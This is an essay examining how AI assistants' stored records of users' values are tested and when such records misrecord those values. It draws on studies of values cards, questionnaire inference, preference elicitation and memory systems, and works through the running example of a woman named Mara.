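
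Her reply is fair, but it shows that a person can keep a commitment to something terrible. A soldier who says "I value toughness" and lives up to it has described himself accurately, even though this kind of toughness isn't worth valuing. He may still have left out part of what he values, if his revulsion comes from a concern for the prisoners that he won't acknowledge.

### What resolve cannot change

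The commitment view best answers the puzzle when a person is taking up a value or trying to keep it. It then explains how Mara can help make her statement true without being free to say whatever she likes. Her later conduct can show that she was insincere or has not followed through, and her reasons can show that she is only living up to a label. Unlike Wright's judgement-dependence, the commitment view doesn't require that her own judgement normally settles whether her statement is true.

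Treating an avowal as a commitment doesn't help with claims about past values. Suppose that in November Mara tells her father, "I've always valued candour." She can deliberate about what to care about from now on, but not about what she cared about last winter. Moran makes a similar point about a man who comes to believe that his guilt was baseless. His guilt may give way to relief, but the new belief doesn't change what he felt before.

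"I've always valued candour" is therefore a report, and Mara has to support it with evidence from that time. Leaving out the paragraph counts against the report but doesn't refute it, because she may have valued candour and been too frightened to read the paragraph aloud. It would help to know whether she lay awake over the omission or soon forgot it. Her year of honesty since then might even mislead her by making her remember herself as more candid than she was.

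## How AI records of people's values are tested

Suppose an AI assistant that drafts Mara's emails has stored the line "Mara values candour", and its developers want to know whether this is accurate. Researchers have tested such records in four ways. They ask people whether the record is right, compare it with people's answers to a questionnaire, use it to predict further choices, and compare its errors with people's own inconsistency when they answer the same question twice. If Taylor is right, however, making a record may also change the value it describes, so a record could do well on a test partly because making it changed the person's values.

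### Values cards

The project that draws most on Taylor is Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman's *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They wanted to collect values that could guide a chatbot's replies. Following Taylor's work on strong evaluation, they defined a value as a criterion that people use in choosing and that is not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants a place that is open and that allows for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something the person values.

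The study used GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, to interview 500 Americans, a sample representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three awkward requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do, and said what the chatbot should take into account. If someone replied with a slogan like "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask what they had paid attention to in similar choices of their own, or what a person they admired would pay attention to.

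GPT-4 used the answers to write a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The list makes a card more specific than a word like "honesty", which can mean choosing precise phrasings to one person and noticing whether their words feel true as they speak to another. Participants could edit a card until they were satisfied with it, and 97% ended up with one.

Afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well, and people whose first replies had been ideological felt this as much as anyone else. But the survey measures acceptance, which is weak evidence of accuracy when people would also accept a wrong description. Participants had also already had the chance to edit out whatever they disliked. That is a good feature in a tool, but it made approval more likely and left fewer errors for the survey to detect.

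The percentage would mean more if some participants had unknowingly received a stranger's card. Suppose 70% of those participants would have said the card represented them well. If a given card was equally likely to be the right one or a stranger's, that answer would raise the chance that it was the right one from 50% to only 56%. One result suggests that the cards had broad appeal. When participants chose which values would be wise to apply to their request, they picked cards written for a different request as often as cards written for their own, about 38% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. But a card that appeals to people across situations may also appeal to people who have never lived by it.

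Participants also reported having a better idea of what mattered to them afterward. They may have noticed values they already had, or the interview may have helped to form those values. A survey at the end cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the card would fit the participant's values in both cases.

### Stories about becoming wiser

The participants also judged changes of value. Klingefjord and colleagues took this idea from Taylor's notion of epistemic gain. They define one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with other concerns.

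GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. One arrow leads from giving people a list of diverse viewpoints to helping them articulate their own understanding. When the researchers showed participants where their own value was in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair.

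The graph contained only one small cycle, so participants' judgements were largely consistent. But GPT-4 had written every story to make the change look like a plausible gain. Klingefjord and colleagues say this makes the method susceptible to model bias, and that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. One test would be to have the model write an equally good story about the reverse change and show it to a different group. If most people in each group approved of the change they read about, they would be responding to the storytelling.

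The participants judged a fictional character's change. Someone can agree that the character became wiser without having made that change or wanting to make it, so even an unbiased story would not test the accuracy of a person's record.

Klingefjord writes in *Wise AI* that the group's next step was to generate synthetic data and fine-tune an open model. Its later work is more theoretical. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls for "thick models of value" with enough structure to separate lasting values from cravings, fads and slogans. It describes such models as still mostly theoretical and cites the values cards as an early example.

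They also criticise systems that store values as plain text. They warn that when the text comes out of a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from suggestions they simply accepted. This is a good objection, but it also applies to values cards, which come out of conversations with an AI too. Asking what people pay attention to can keep a slogan off the card, though it cannot show whether the participant or GPT-4 first thought of an item on the list. Researchers could use the transcripts to count how many items on each card the participant mentioned before GPT-4 did.

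Other researchers have tried to improve how studies measure acceptance. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, found that earlier user studies relied on unvalidated rating scales, and developed a 13-item scale with statements such as that the system "knows why I prefer a certain action". Hundreds of people tried it on videos and chats, including one in which an AI travel agent confuses London, England, with London, Ontario. The researchers did not retest people later, because they think that how aligned a system seems depends on the interaction and is not a stable trait of the user. Their scale should make studies easier to compare, but it measures whether people feel understood, which they can feel even when the system is wrong about them.

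### Answering a questionnaire for someone else

A questionnaire lets researchers compare an AI record of someone's values with something other than that person's reaction to it. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat for about a month with a bot called Day, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed Day to talk as a good friend would and did not mention values in the instructions. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages about topics like rodeos, video games and stress at work.

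They also filled in a standard questionnaire that measures 19 values with three items each. Each item describes a person to whom something is important, such as caring for nature, and respondents rate how much they resemble that person, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A language model then answered all 57 items for each participant, using only the chats.

The model gave exactly the participant's answer 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. If the model and the participants had both picked numbers at random, they would have matched 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. When Yun and colleagues combined the items into values, the correlation between the model's scores and the participants' was about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 would mean no relationship.

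Real answers are not random, however, and this matters for the results for individual values. The last column gives weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
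| Freedom to develop one's own ideas | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The model's predictions for freedom of thought were within one point three times out of four, but they hardly distinguished participants who valued it more from those who valued it less. Most participants probably rated this value highly, so a model that answered 5 for everybody would have done well. The predictions for humility were close less often but much better at distinguishing who valued it more. Kappa is therefore more useful than the share of predictions within one point for judging whether a record of one person is accurate.

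The model also made systematic errors, overestimating how much participants valued directing their own lives and underestimating how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that this tendency came from its training data. The chats may also have contributed, since people who care about family customs might not discuss them with an online friend.

These figures describe one model from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even with better models, the method would still be limited because the questionnaire answers are self-interpretations too. If a month of chatting with Day changed how someone saw themselves, their questionnaire answers afterwards would reflect the change, and the model could match those answers perfectly. Researchers could look for such a change by giving people the questionnaire before and after the month.

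### Choosing between charts blind

In a two-hour interview, each participant compared a chart of their own questionnaire answers with a chart of the model's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought their own chart represented their values better. If they had chosen at random, 15 or more would have done so only about 2% of the time. Most participants could therefore tell the difference, though some may have remembered their answers. The other five preferred the model's chart, which is still a respectable result for a record based on casual conversation.

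Yun and colleagues also ran a test with deliberately wrong descriptions, which the survey about values cards lacked. A model answered questions in four versions of the participant's voice, and participants rated how much each answer was like them without knowing how the model had produced it. These were the average ratings, out of 6, on questions that participants had written themselves, such as what love means to them:

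| What the model used | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.83 |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the participant's values | 2.27 |

Participants did not accept just any description, but answers based on random values still scored slightly above 3.5, the midpoint of the scale. Two participants said that these answers were nice, or general enough to cover any kind of value. A rating of 4 would therefore be weaker evidence that a record is accurate than it seems. The ratings also reflected style as well as values. Some answers expressed what a participant believed in words the participant would never use, and others may have scored higher because they imitated how the participant texts.

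### How participants explained the disagreements

After the blind comparison, participants could read the model's reasons for each of its 57 answers. Some blamed themselves for the differences. One had misread questions about leadership. Another said Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of a scale, and she might give stronger answers if she took the questionnaire again. Others said Day had seen only one side of them.

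In several cases the model had misread its evidence. It rated one man 2 for wanting to be wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab, but he had rated himself 5. It rated a woman 6 for wanting never to be shamed, because she had described herself as embarrassed to exist. She had rated herself 3 and explained that she doesn't really care what other people think of her. The model had confused embarrassment with concern for her reputation, which are different imports in Taylor's sense.

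A historian gave herself a 5 for caring about nature, but the model gave her a 2. She thought the 2 was fair because she cares a lot about nature but does little about it. Both scores may be right if hers describes what she thinks is worth caring about and the model's describes how she lives. Mara's statement that she values candour could be read in the same two ways.

In the most worrying case, a doctoral student had given himself 5 for wanting his country to be secure and stable, and the model gave him 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about it. The subject had never come up in his chats. But when he read the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." If he had retaken the questionnaire that day and answered 3, the model's error would have shrunk from three points to one, although the model had no new evidence. He might have learned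 something about himself, or he might have given in to a fluent explanation.

This problem doesn't affect the agreement figures, because participants filled in the questionnaire before they read any explanations. It does affect their later opinions of the model. Yun and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish between how well a record seems to fit and how well it actually fits. They recommend that such systems also present reasons against their own conclusions, to make it easier for users to disagree.

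### Predicting held-out choices

People may like a description of their values that doesn't help predict their choices. Researchers can check for this by building a record from some of a person's choices and testing whether it predicts the rest. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, did this with 26 people from academic communities.

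Participants compared pairs of imaginary results of the American system for allocating donor hearts. Each result listed six outcomes, including the years of life gained per heart, the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list, and the transplant rate among disadvantaged patients. Participants said which result they preferred or that the two were too close to call. An algorithm chose each comparison based on earlier answers and stopped when it had narrowed down the person's priorities, which took about 40 comparisons on average.

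The record of a person's values was a set of six weights that add up to 1. With each outcome rescaled to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the score of a result is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

where each w is a weight and each x is an outcome. The average participant gave years of life a weight of 0.37 and survival on the waiting list a weight of 0.28. Suppose result A is better by 0.2 on years of life, result B is better by 0.3 on survival, and they are otherwise equal. A gains 0.37 × 0.2 = 0.074 and B gains 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.084, so these weights predict a narrow preference for B.

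Each participant then made ten further choices between randomly selected pairs. The weights predicted 75.8% of these correctly, or 80.0% without the 12 answers of "too close to call". Zilberstein and colleagues also report 91.2% when a prediction counts as wrong only if the scores contradict the participant's answer by more than 0.1. In the example, weights that favoured B would then count as correct even if the participant chose A. This tolerance is a reasonable way to show that most of the errors were on close calls, but 75.8% is the better measure of how often the record was right.

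Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in words. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models these explanations and the participants' earlier choices, but none of the models predicted better than the weights. The weights were right 82.3% of the time for this group, while the best language model was right 73.1% of the time without access to the weights and 79.2% with it. The smaller gap is only four answers out of 130, so it is weak evidence that words add nothing.

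A flattering record is less likely to predict a participant's choices than to win their acceptance, but making the record can still shape the choices it predicts. Few people have a settled view on how many years of life would make up for more deaths on a waiting list. After 40 comparisons a participant may have worked out a rule, and the last ten choices came immediately afterwards. The weights would then describe the rule well, even if the participant had no such rule an hour earlier and soon forgot it. Asking for ten choices before the comparisons and ten a month later would show whether the rule was new and whether it lasted.

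The study also left out people who gave up partway, after about eight comparisons on average. Some may have been busy, but others may have found that the questions did not suit how they think about transplants.

Correct predictions also don't show how people understand their choices. One participant may give years of life a high weight because wasting a heart would dishonour the donor, and another because doing so is efficient. The same weights would predict both participants' choices equally well. On Taylor's view the two have different values, as did the two men who resisted cake, one for the sake of dignity and the other for health. A new kind of question, such as whether a family may decide who receives a relative's heart, might reveal the difference, but these six outcomes would not.

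### Retest consistency as a ceiling

When a record predicts three choices out of four, the misses may come from errors in the record or from inconsistency in the person's answers. Someone who answers the same question differently on Monday and Thursday will sometimes contradict even a perfect record. In studies described in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, answering the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On average, they changed their answers to controversial cases around 10% to 18% of the time.

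Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when both patients had several points in their favour.

Given these figures, it seems fairer to score a record by dividing its accuracy by the best accuracy anyone could achieve. If someone departs from their usual answer 15% of the time, a record that always gives the usual answer will be right 85% of the time. A record that is right 75.8% of the time would then score 75.8/85, or about 89%. This is only an illustration, because the heart study did not repeat its questions and the kidney figures may not apply to it.

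*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a larger study that also used people's consistency as a benchmark. A research team built AI agents to stand in for 1,052 Americans and tested them on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The team scored each agent against how consistently the real person repeated their own answers on a retest. Agents built from interviews came close to that level, and agents given only people's demographic details did worse.

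Coming close to a person's own consistency sounds like near perfection, but it is a slightly lower bar. Suppose a woman chooses patient A 80% of the time whenever she sees a certain pair, and that her answers don't influence each other. Two of her answers will agree with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

If a person answers A 80% of the time, a record that always predicts A will be right 80% of the time, which is more often than her own answers match on a retest. Her retest result therefore limits the accuracy of a record that copies one of her earlier answers, but not of one that predicts her usual answer. An agent that only equals her retest result may still lack information about her.

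The kidney study also shows how much inconsistency limits prediction. Keswani and colleagues trained models on each participant's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. For the least stable participants, the error rate also generally rose as more questions passed after training.

### Change and noise

Dividing by consistency treats every changed answer as noise, but some changes may be improvements. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. The participants may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer should ignore the change in the first case and update the record in the second. A developer cannot tell which happened from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for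 their reasons.

If researchers had asked Mara about her visits before and after her cousin's remark, she would have said "duty" first and then "love". The change would have counted as inconsistency in a retest score, even if she had good reasons for it.

A record can also make people look more consistent than they were. Someone who has read an AI's description of their values may repeat it at the next session, much as the Swedish participants accepted a falsified answer. Their consistency would not be evidence that the description was right to begin with.

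The four tests compare as follows:

| Test | Main example | Result | What it would miss if recording shapes the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Klingefjord and colleagues: 500 people, values cards | 89.1% felt well represented | Whether the person held the value before the interview |
| Agreement with a questionnaire | Yun and colleagues: 20 people, 57 items | 30.1% exact, 63.6% within one point | Whether the chats changed the answers on both sides |
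| Prediction of held-out choices | Zilberstein and colleagues: 26 people, ten choices each | 75.8% correct | Whether the person worked out their priorities while answering |
| Comparison with retest consistency | 1,052 agents described in *Probable but Not Valid* | Interview-based agents came close to people's own consistency | Whether people are consistent because of the interview or record, and whether a changed answer is a gain |

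The percentages in the table are not comparable. Guessing would get about half of the heart choices right but only a sixth of the questionnaire items, and nobody knows how many people would have felt well represented by a stranger's values card.

### Measuring the effect of a record

Researchers could measure how much a record of people's values shapes them by choosing at random who reads theirs. Suppose 300 people make a set of choices, and a model that has never talked to them uses their old emails to write a record of each person's values. A third read their record, a third read a version in which the researchers have secretly reversed a value, and the rest read nothing. A month later, everyone makes the same choices again.

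In a hypothetical result, the accurate descriptions predict 70% of choices in every group at the start. After a month, they predict 78% among people who read them and 71% among people who read nothing. The best estimate is that reading the description added seven percentage points, though with groups this small, some of the difference could be chance. A developer who tested the record only at the end, and only on people who had read it, would report 78% and overstate how well it had originally described them.

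The group with the reversed value would show whether people also move towards a false description. If they moved as far towards it as the others moved towards an accurate one, the rise to 78% would not show that people had recognised themselves. If they moved much less, something in them was resisting the false description, and that would be better evidence for the accurate one than people's reports that it felt right. The researchers would have to tell this group about the reversal afterwards and check that the correction had worked.

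## What would count as an AI misrecording someone's values

An AI system misrecords someone's values when it stores a description of those values that is wrong by a stated standard. The standard matters because the same description can be right by one standard and wrong by another. If Mara boasted of her candour while hiding bad news from everyone she knew, the entry "values candour" would fit what she said about herself but not how she behaved.

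AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act on human values, but they have rarely said what they mean by values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. In addition, 82% of the papers used preferences as a substitute for values, although Mara might make the same choices out of duty as out of love.

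Someone checking a record can compare it with what the person said, what they felt and did before, what they would say after an honest challenge, or what they care about now.

### What the person said

The simplest check is to compare an entry with the conversation it came from. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored, using chat histories donated by 80 people. About half the memories described the user's psychology, mostly their preferences and goals. In 96% of cases, the researchers found no request to store anything.

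A language model then rated how well each memory followed from the user's history. It classed 77% as repeating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend's party.

These figures are fairly reassuring, but the history the model used included earlier memories as well as the user's own messages, so one mistaken memory could have counted as support for the next.

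Models go wrong more often when a task requires more information than they have. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and set them tasks such as choosing a gift or describing the person's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person rested on a stereotype or on nothing. The rate ranged from 27% for concrete tasks like the gift to 59% for imaginative ones like the apartment. A guess in a playful description does little harm unless it is saved to memory.

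Sun and colleagues count an unsupported claim as an error even if it is true. This is the right rule when the standard is what the person said. If an assistant correctly guesses that Mara loves opera, it has still recorded something she never told it, and its next guess may be wrong.

Users can notice such errors when they see what a model has inferred about them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 people inferences that a model had drawn from their ChatGPT histories. The participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate and about 10% as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the system mistook a detail in it for a fact about them. Another wanted to reply "I only asked you one time" when the system inferred a habit from a single request.

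### What the person felt and did before

An AI's record can repeat a person's words exactly and still misdescribe their values, because people misunderstand themselves and leave things out. The evidence for whether the record is accurate is how the person felt and behaved before it was made.

In the study by Yun and colleagues, a model judged people's values from a month of casual chat. One man cared a lot about nature and thought his talk of meditation should have revealed it, but the model rated his concern for nature 2 out of 6. His complaint is only partly fair, since plenty of people meditate without caring about nature. But the model had no good evidence for a low score either. An accurate record would have left the rating blank, but the model had to answer every question.

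Another man enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot, and the model rated his desire for power over people a 5. He had given himself a 2, and explained that he was curious about how others respond and did not want to control them. The model had correctly identified something he did but attributed it to the wrong motive. His behaviour elsewhere could help decide between the two accounts, by showing whether he loses interest once he knows how someone will react, as a curious man would, or keeps going for as long as people obey.

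### What the person would say after an honest challenge

People also accept wrong descriptions, so what they would say after an honest challenge is a better standard than their first reaction to an entry. The challenger would give them the evidence for and against the entry, offer at least one rival description and explain how the entry came about.

The man who provoked the chatbot faced something close to this. He read the model's argument that he wanted power and could say why he still disagreed. The doctoral student who decided that he didn't really think about his country's security had heard only one side. If someone had pointed out that the subject had never come up in his chats, he might have kept his original answer.

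This standard is harder to apply than the others because most people never face such a challenge, and someone who does might answer two challengers differently. If Mara said "duty" to one and "love" to the other, and could give no reason for preferring either answer, the accurate entry would be that she hasn't settled the question.

### What the person cares about now

An entry can be right when an assistant stores it and wrong by the time the assistant uses it. Smart and colleagues found that 53% of the papers they read treated values as static. The figure is rough because they counted a paper as static if it didn't explain changes in values, and the annotators agreed on this question only 51% of the time. But *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) also argues that existing memory systems generally assume stable preferences and can therefore give answers based on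 outdated ones.

Preferences do move. For Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, 160 people named an experience they had planned for the next two weeks and six of their preferences that it might affect. They rated these preferences before the event and again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. If someone had four such events in six months, each with the same independent chance of this, the probability of at least one shift would be

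1 − 0.825⁴ ≈ 54%.

Some of the change may have occurred because people often answer the same question differently when asked twice. The preferences also covered things like food, daily rhythms and work style, which probably change faster than a daughter's devotion to her father.

Li and colleagues then tested 25 models on six-month chat histories of simulated users. In one history, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice, but never says so. The models had to choose the reply that suited her current preference. The best model answered 52.8% of all the questions correctly, though the researchers had selected them to be hard. When models chose wrongly, they picked the outdated preference slightly more often than chance.

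Two newer models, from OpenAI and Google, still got only 27% and 58% right when they were given only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 percentage points. The models had the evidence but did not infer the change from it, so asking the user would have helped more than searching the history again.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested for a similar failure. A user says he enjoys cycling to work, and months later mentions that he has broken his leg. An assistant should stop suggesting bicycle routes, even though he hasn't said he no longer cycles. The best model tested scored 55.2% on such cases.

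The example also shows how an assistant could overcorrect. A broken leg stops a man from cycling, but he may love it as much as ever. An assistant that deleted "enjoys cycling" along with "cycles to work" would record a change in his values when only his circumstances had changed.

Passing moods cause the opposite problem. Yun and colleagues worry that a system first used during exam stress may store the stress as a lasting trait. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) points out that a burst of interest may be a short-term need, curiosity about an event or the start of a permanent interest. On its test of whether models detect that a short-term preference has expired, the best method scored 79.9% but relied on outdated preferences 25.7% of the time.

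### Mara and her assistant

Suppose that Mara starts using an assistant while she still calls her visits a duty, a few months before her cousin's remark.

On 3 March, a woman asks her AI assistant to help her turn down a choir that meets on Tuesdays. She types, "I can't. It's my duty to be with Dad in the evenings." The assistant stores the entry "values duty to family".

On 10 March she finds the entry in a list of memories. She hasn't rung her aunt since Christmas and rarely sees her nephew, but she likes the description and leaves it there. She soon starts ringing her aunt every Sunday.

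In June her cousin points out how late she stays at her father's, and she begins to call it love. She doesn't tell the assistant this. In July, while asking the assistant for a recipe, she mentions that she and her father were up until eleven again, laughing at an old radio comedy.

On 10 September her brother offers to take over the evenings, and she asks the assistant whether to agree. It retrieves the entry and advises her to accept, because her father will be well cared for and she will have done her duty.

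| Date | Standard | Is "values duty to family" wrong? | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | What she said | "Duty" is right, "family" is wrong | Her message, which mentions only her father |
| 3 March | What she felt and did before | "Family" is wrong, and "duty" may leave something out | Her phone bill, and how late she stayed at her father's that winter |
| 10 March | What she would say after an honest challenge | "Family" is wrong, although she accepted it | Whether she keeps the entry when someone reminds her about her aunt |
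| 10 September | What she cares about now | "Family" is right, but "duty" leaves out her love for her father | Her Sunday calls, the July message, and how she feels about giving up the evenings |

The assistant's advice in September would suit someone who visits only from duty and would be relieved to stop, but Mara would miss the evenings. Although nothing in the entry ruled out love, the assistant treated the entry as a complete account of why she goes. An omission can therefore do as much damage as a falsehood when a system uses the record to give advice.

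Whether "duty" was already inadequate in March depends on what those earlier evenings were like. If she was staying until eleven all winter because she enjoyed her father's company, the March entry left out her love from the start, and someone should correct it. If she used to hurry home after the washing-up and the love grew over the summer, the entry was right about her father in March, so they should leave it alone and add a new one for September.

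### An entry that became true

"Family" is the hard case. It was wrong when the assistant stored it, but it became true because Mara adopted it. By September she had driven her aunt to three hospital appointments and paid for her nephew's school trip, which she could barely afford.

The assistant still misrecorded Mara's values in March. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that a shop has closed, so customers stay away and the shop goes out of business. The report was false when it appeared, and the later closure does not make it good reporting. Likewise, Mara's conduct since March supports a new entry about September but not the old one about March.

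A developer who checked the entry only in September would miss the error. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), which looks back on the study by Yun and colleagues, reports that the AI affected how participants understood their own values, "reshaping self-perception in the process".

Even so, Mara doesn't have to give up her new concern for her aunt. Dora learned from her parents to call herself generous and could still make generosity her own. Mara could find out whether she has done the same by learning how the entry came about. If she says she is glad of the mistake because her aunt was lonely, she has a reason for her concern that doesn't depend on the entry. If she feels she has spent six months living up to a clerical error, she may want to drop the concern.

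### Recording only what people say

One way to prevent errors like "family" is to forbid inference. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, used such a rule to analyse short statements by 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. They told a language model to code only values clearly present in the text. For each value, the model had to give its evidence before deciding whether the person wanted it, opposed it, was mixed or unclear about it, or had not mentioned it.

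The last option prevents a system from treating silence as indifference, as the model did with the doctoral student. None of the 1,500 people asked for an AI that seeks meaning in life, but many of them presumably care about meaning in their own lives, and this option avoids the absurd conclusion that they don't.

The rule requires more judgement than it seems to. Two human coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49, and the language model found values more readily than the main human coder did. Almost half of the respondents wanted truthfulness, but some meant cited sources or expert opinion, and others meant a willingness to state unpopular views. A record that kept only the label "truthful" would follow the rule but hide this disagreement.

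In Mara's case, the rule would have stopped the assistant from writing "family". It would also have stopped the assistant from ever writing "love", since Mara never used that word with it. Someone who applied the rule to Huckleberry Finn would record his belief that slaves are property and miss his loyalty to Jim.

Conduct can fill some of these gaps, but it needs interpretation too. The model that took a cheap kebab as evidence of a man's attitude to wealth was also inferring values from conduct. Conduct is better evidence when it recurs, requires some sacrifice and is hard to explain in other ways. Staying until eleven night after night, even though the cooking and washing-up are done, meets all three conditions, whereas buying a cheap lunch meets none of them.

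An assistant also sees very little of what people do. Mara mentions her father's flat to hers only when she needs a recipe or an excuse. The sensible compromise is for the assistant to record what she did, such as "stayed until eleven on 12 July", and keep any conclusion about her motives separate.

### What a checkable record contains

Each standard depends on what the record preserves. To compare an entry with what Mara said, people need her words kept separate from the assistant's interpretation of them. To compare it with her earlier life, they need evidence from that time. An honest challenge also requires the evidence against the entry and the context of her words. The context matters because Mara wrote "duty" in a message to a choir, where it could have been a polite excuse that nobody would argue with. To tell an outdated entry from a mistaken one, people need the dates of her statements.

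The hard case also requires knowing when she first read the entry. Nothing she said or did before 10 March can have been a response to it, but anything she did afterwards might have been.

If the assistant had kept such a record, it might look like this by September:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Her words | "I can't. It's my duty to be with Dad in the evenings." |
| Date and context | 3 March, turning down a choir |
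| Assistant's gloss | May regard spending evenings with her father as a duty |
| Evidence for | Turned down a film club in February for the same reason |
| Evidence against, or for something more | "Duty" may be an excuse; on 12 July she described staying until eleven and laughing |
| First shown to her | 10 March |
| Her response | "Yes, but only Dad" |
| Ask again | If the arrangements for her father change |

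The last line is a stop condition, which *PersonaMem-v3* suggests memories should include along with recency and counter-evidence. Her brother's offer would have triggered it.

When an AI revises its record of someone's values, it should keep the earlier version. *PACMI* (2026) describes a system that replaced a user's home city, Berlin, with Singapore and then could not recover Berlin when asked where the user had lived before. Similarly, an assistant that replaced "duty" with "love" would lose the fact that Mara ever saw her visits differently, and she would lack that evidence if she later wondered whether the change was a gain.

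Parts of this design already exist. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that separates facts the user stated from conclusions the system drew, and links each conclusion to the messages behind it. Yun and colleagues propose showing stated and inferred values side by side and asking users what has changed recently. A confidence score from the model would not adequately replace these links. Sun and colleagues found that the models that flagged the fewest of their own claims as unsupported tended to make the most unsupported claims, though this result is uncertain because it rests on only 12 models. A single model's flags on its own claims were more useful.

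Users also need to be able to act on what they see. Dash and colleagues note that ChatGPT's users can review, change and delete memories, but a list of memories doesn't show when an entry affects an answer. A participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) complained that the system shows when it updates its memory but not which memory it used. If the assistant had shown Mara the March entry beside its advice in September, she could have spotted the problem immediately.

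Another participant thought users should edit memories themselves, without the model refining them. This would give Mara the final word on the description, but her edits would also be self-interpretations, and she might flatter herself. It would be better to let her add a correction without changing what she originally typed.

The strongest objection to keeping so much is privacy. Dash and colleagues found that 28% of the memories already contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained especially sensitive data, most often about health. A fuller record would contain more such data, including details about Mara's father, who never agreed to have them recorded. She should therefore be able to delete her words and the evidence. If she does, the assistant should also delete its interpretation, because nobody could check it any longer.

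### What a transcript would miss

Someone could accept all this and still think it too cautious. Taylor wanted interpreters to correct people's confused accounts of themselves, and a good interpreter often sees what the person has not said, as Mara's cousin did. An assistant that only quoted Mara would have kept repeating "duty" long after her family knew it was the wrong word.

Yun and colleagues report a case in which a model seemed to show this kind of insight. A participant had never discussed national security with the chatbot, but the model connected his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. It gave him a 5 for caring about his country's stability, the same score he had given himself, and he was struck by its precision. But across all 20 participants, the model's scores for this value had a weighted kappa of only 0.08, so this match may be luck.

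The doctoral student said that he had talked himself into an academic career, but that a wish to be rich still showed in his chats. He also said that the model sometimes captured his real position better than his own answers did. He may be right, but he is also the participant who gave way when the model misread his silence. His agreement with the model is therefore weak evidence unless something else supports it, such as the jobs he applies for.

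These cases justify letting an assistant interpret, as long as it presents its interpretations as guesses and looks for evidence against them. An assistant forbidden to interpret would have given Mara bad advice, but one cheerful message was too little evidence for storing "loves her father" as a fact in July. When she wrote about her brother's offer, the assistant could have reminded her of both the choir and the radio comedy and asked whether she would be relieved to have her evenings back.
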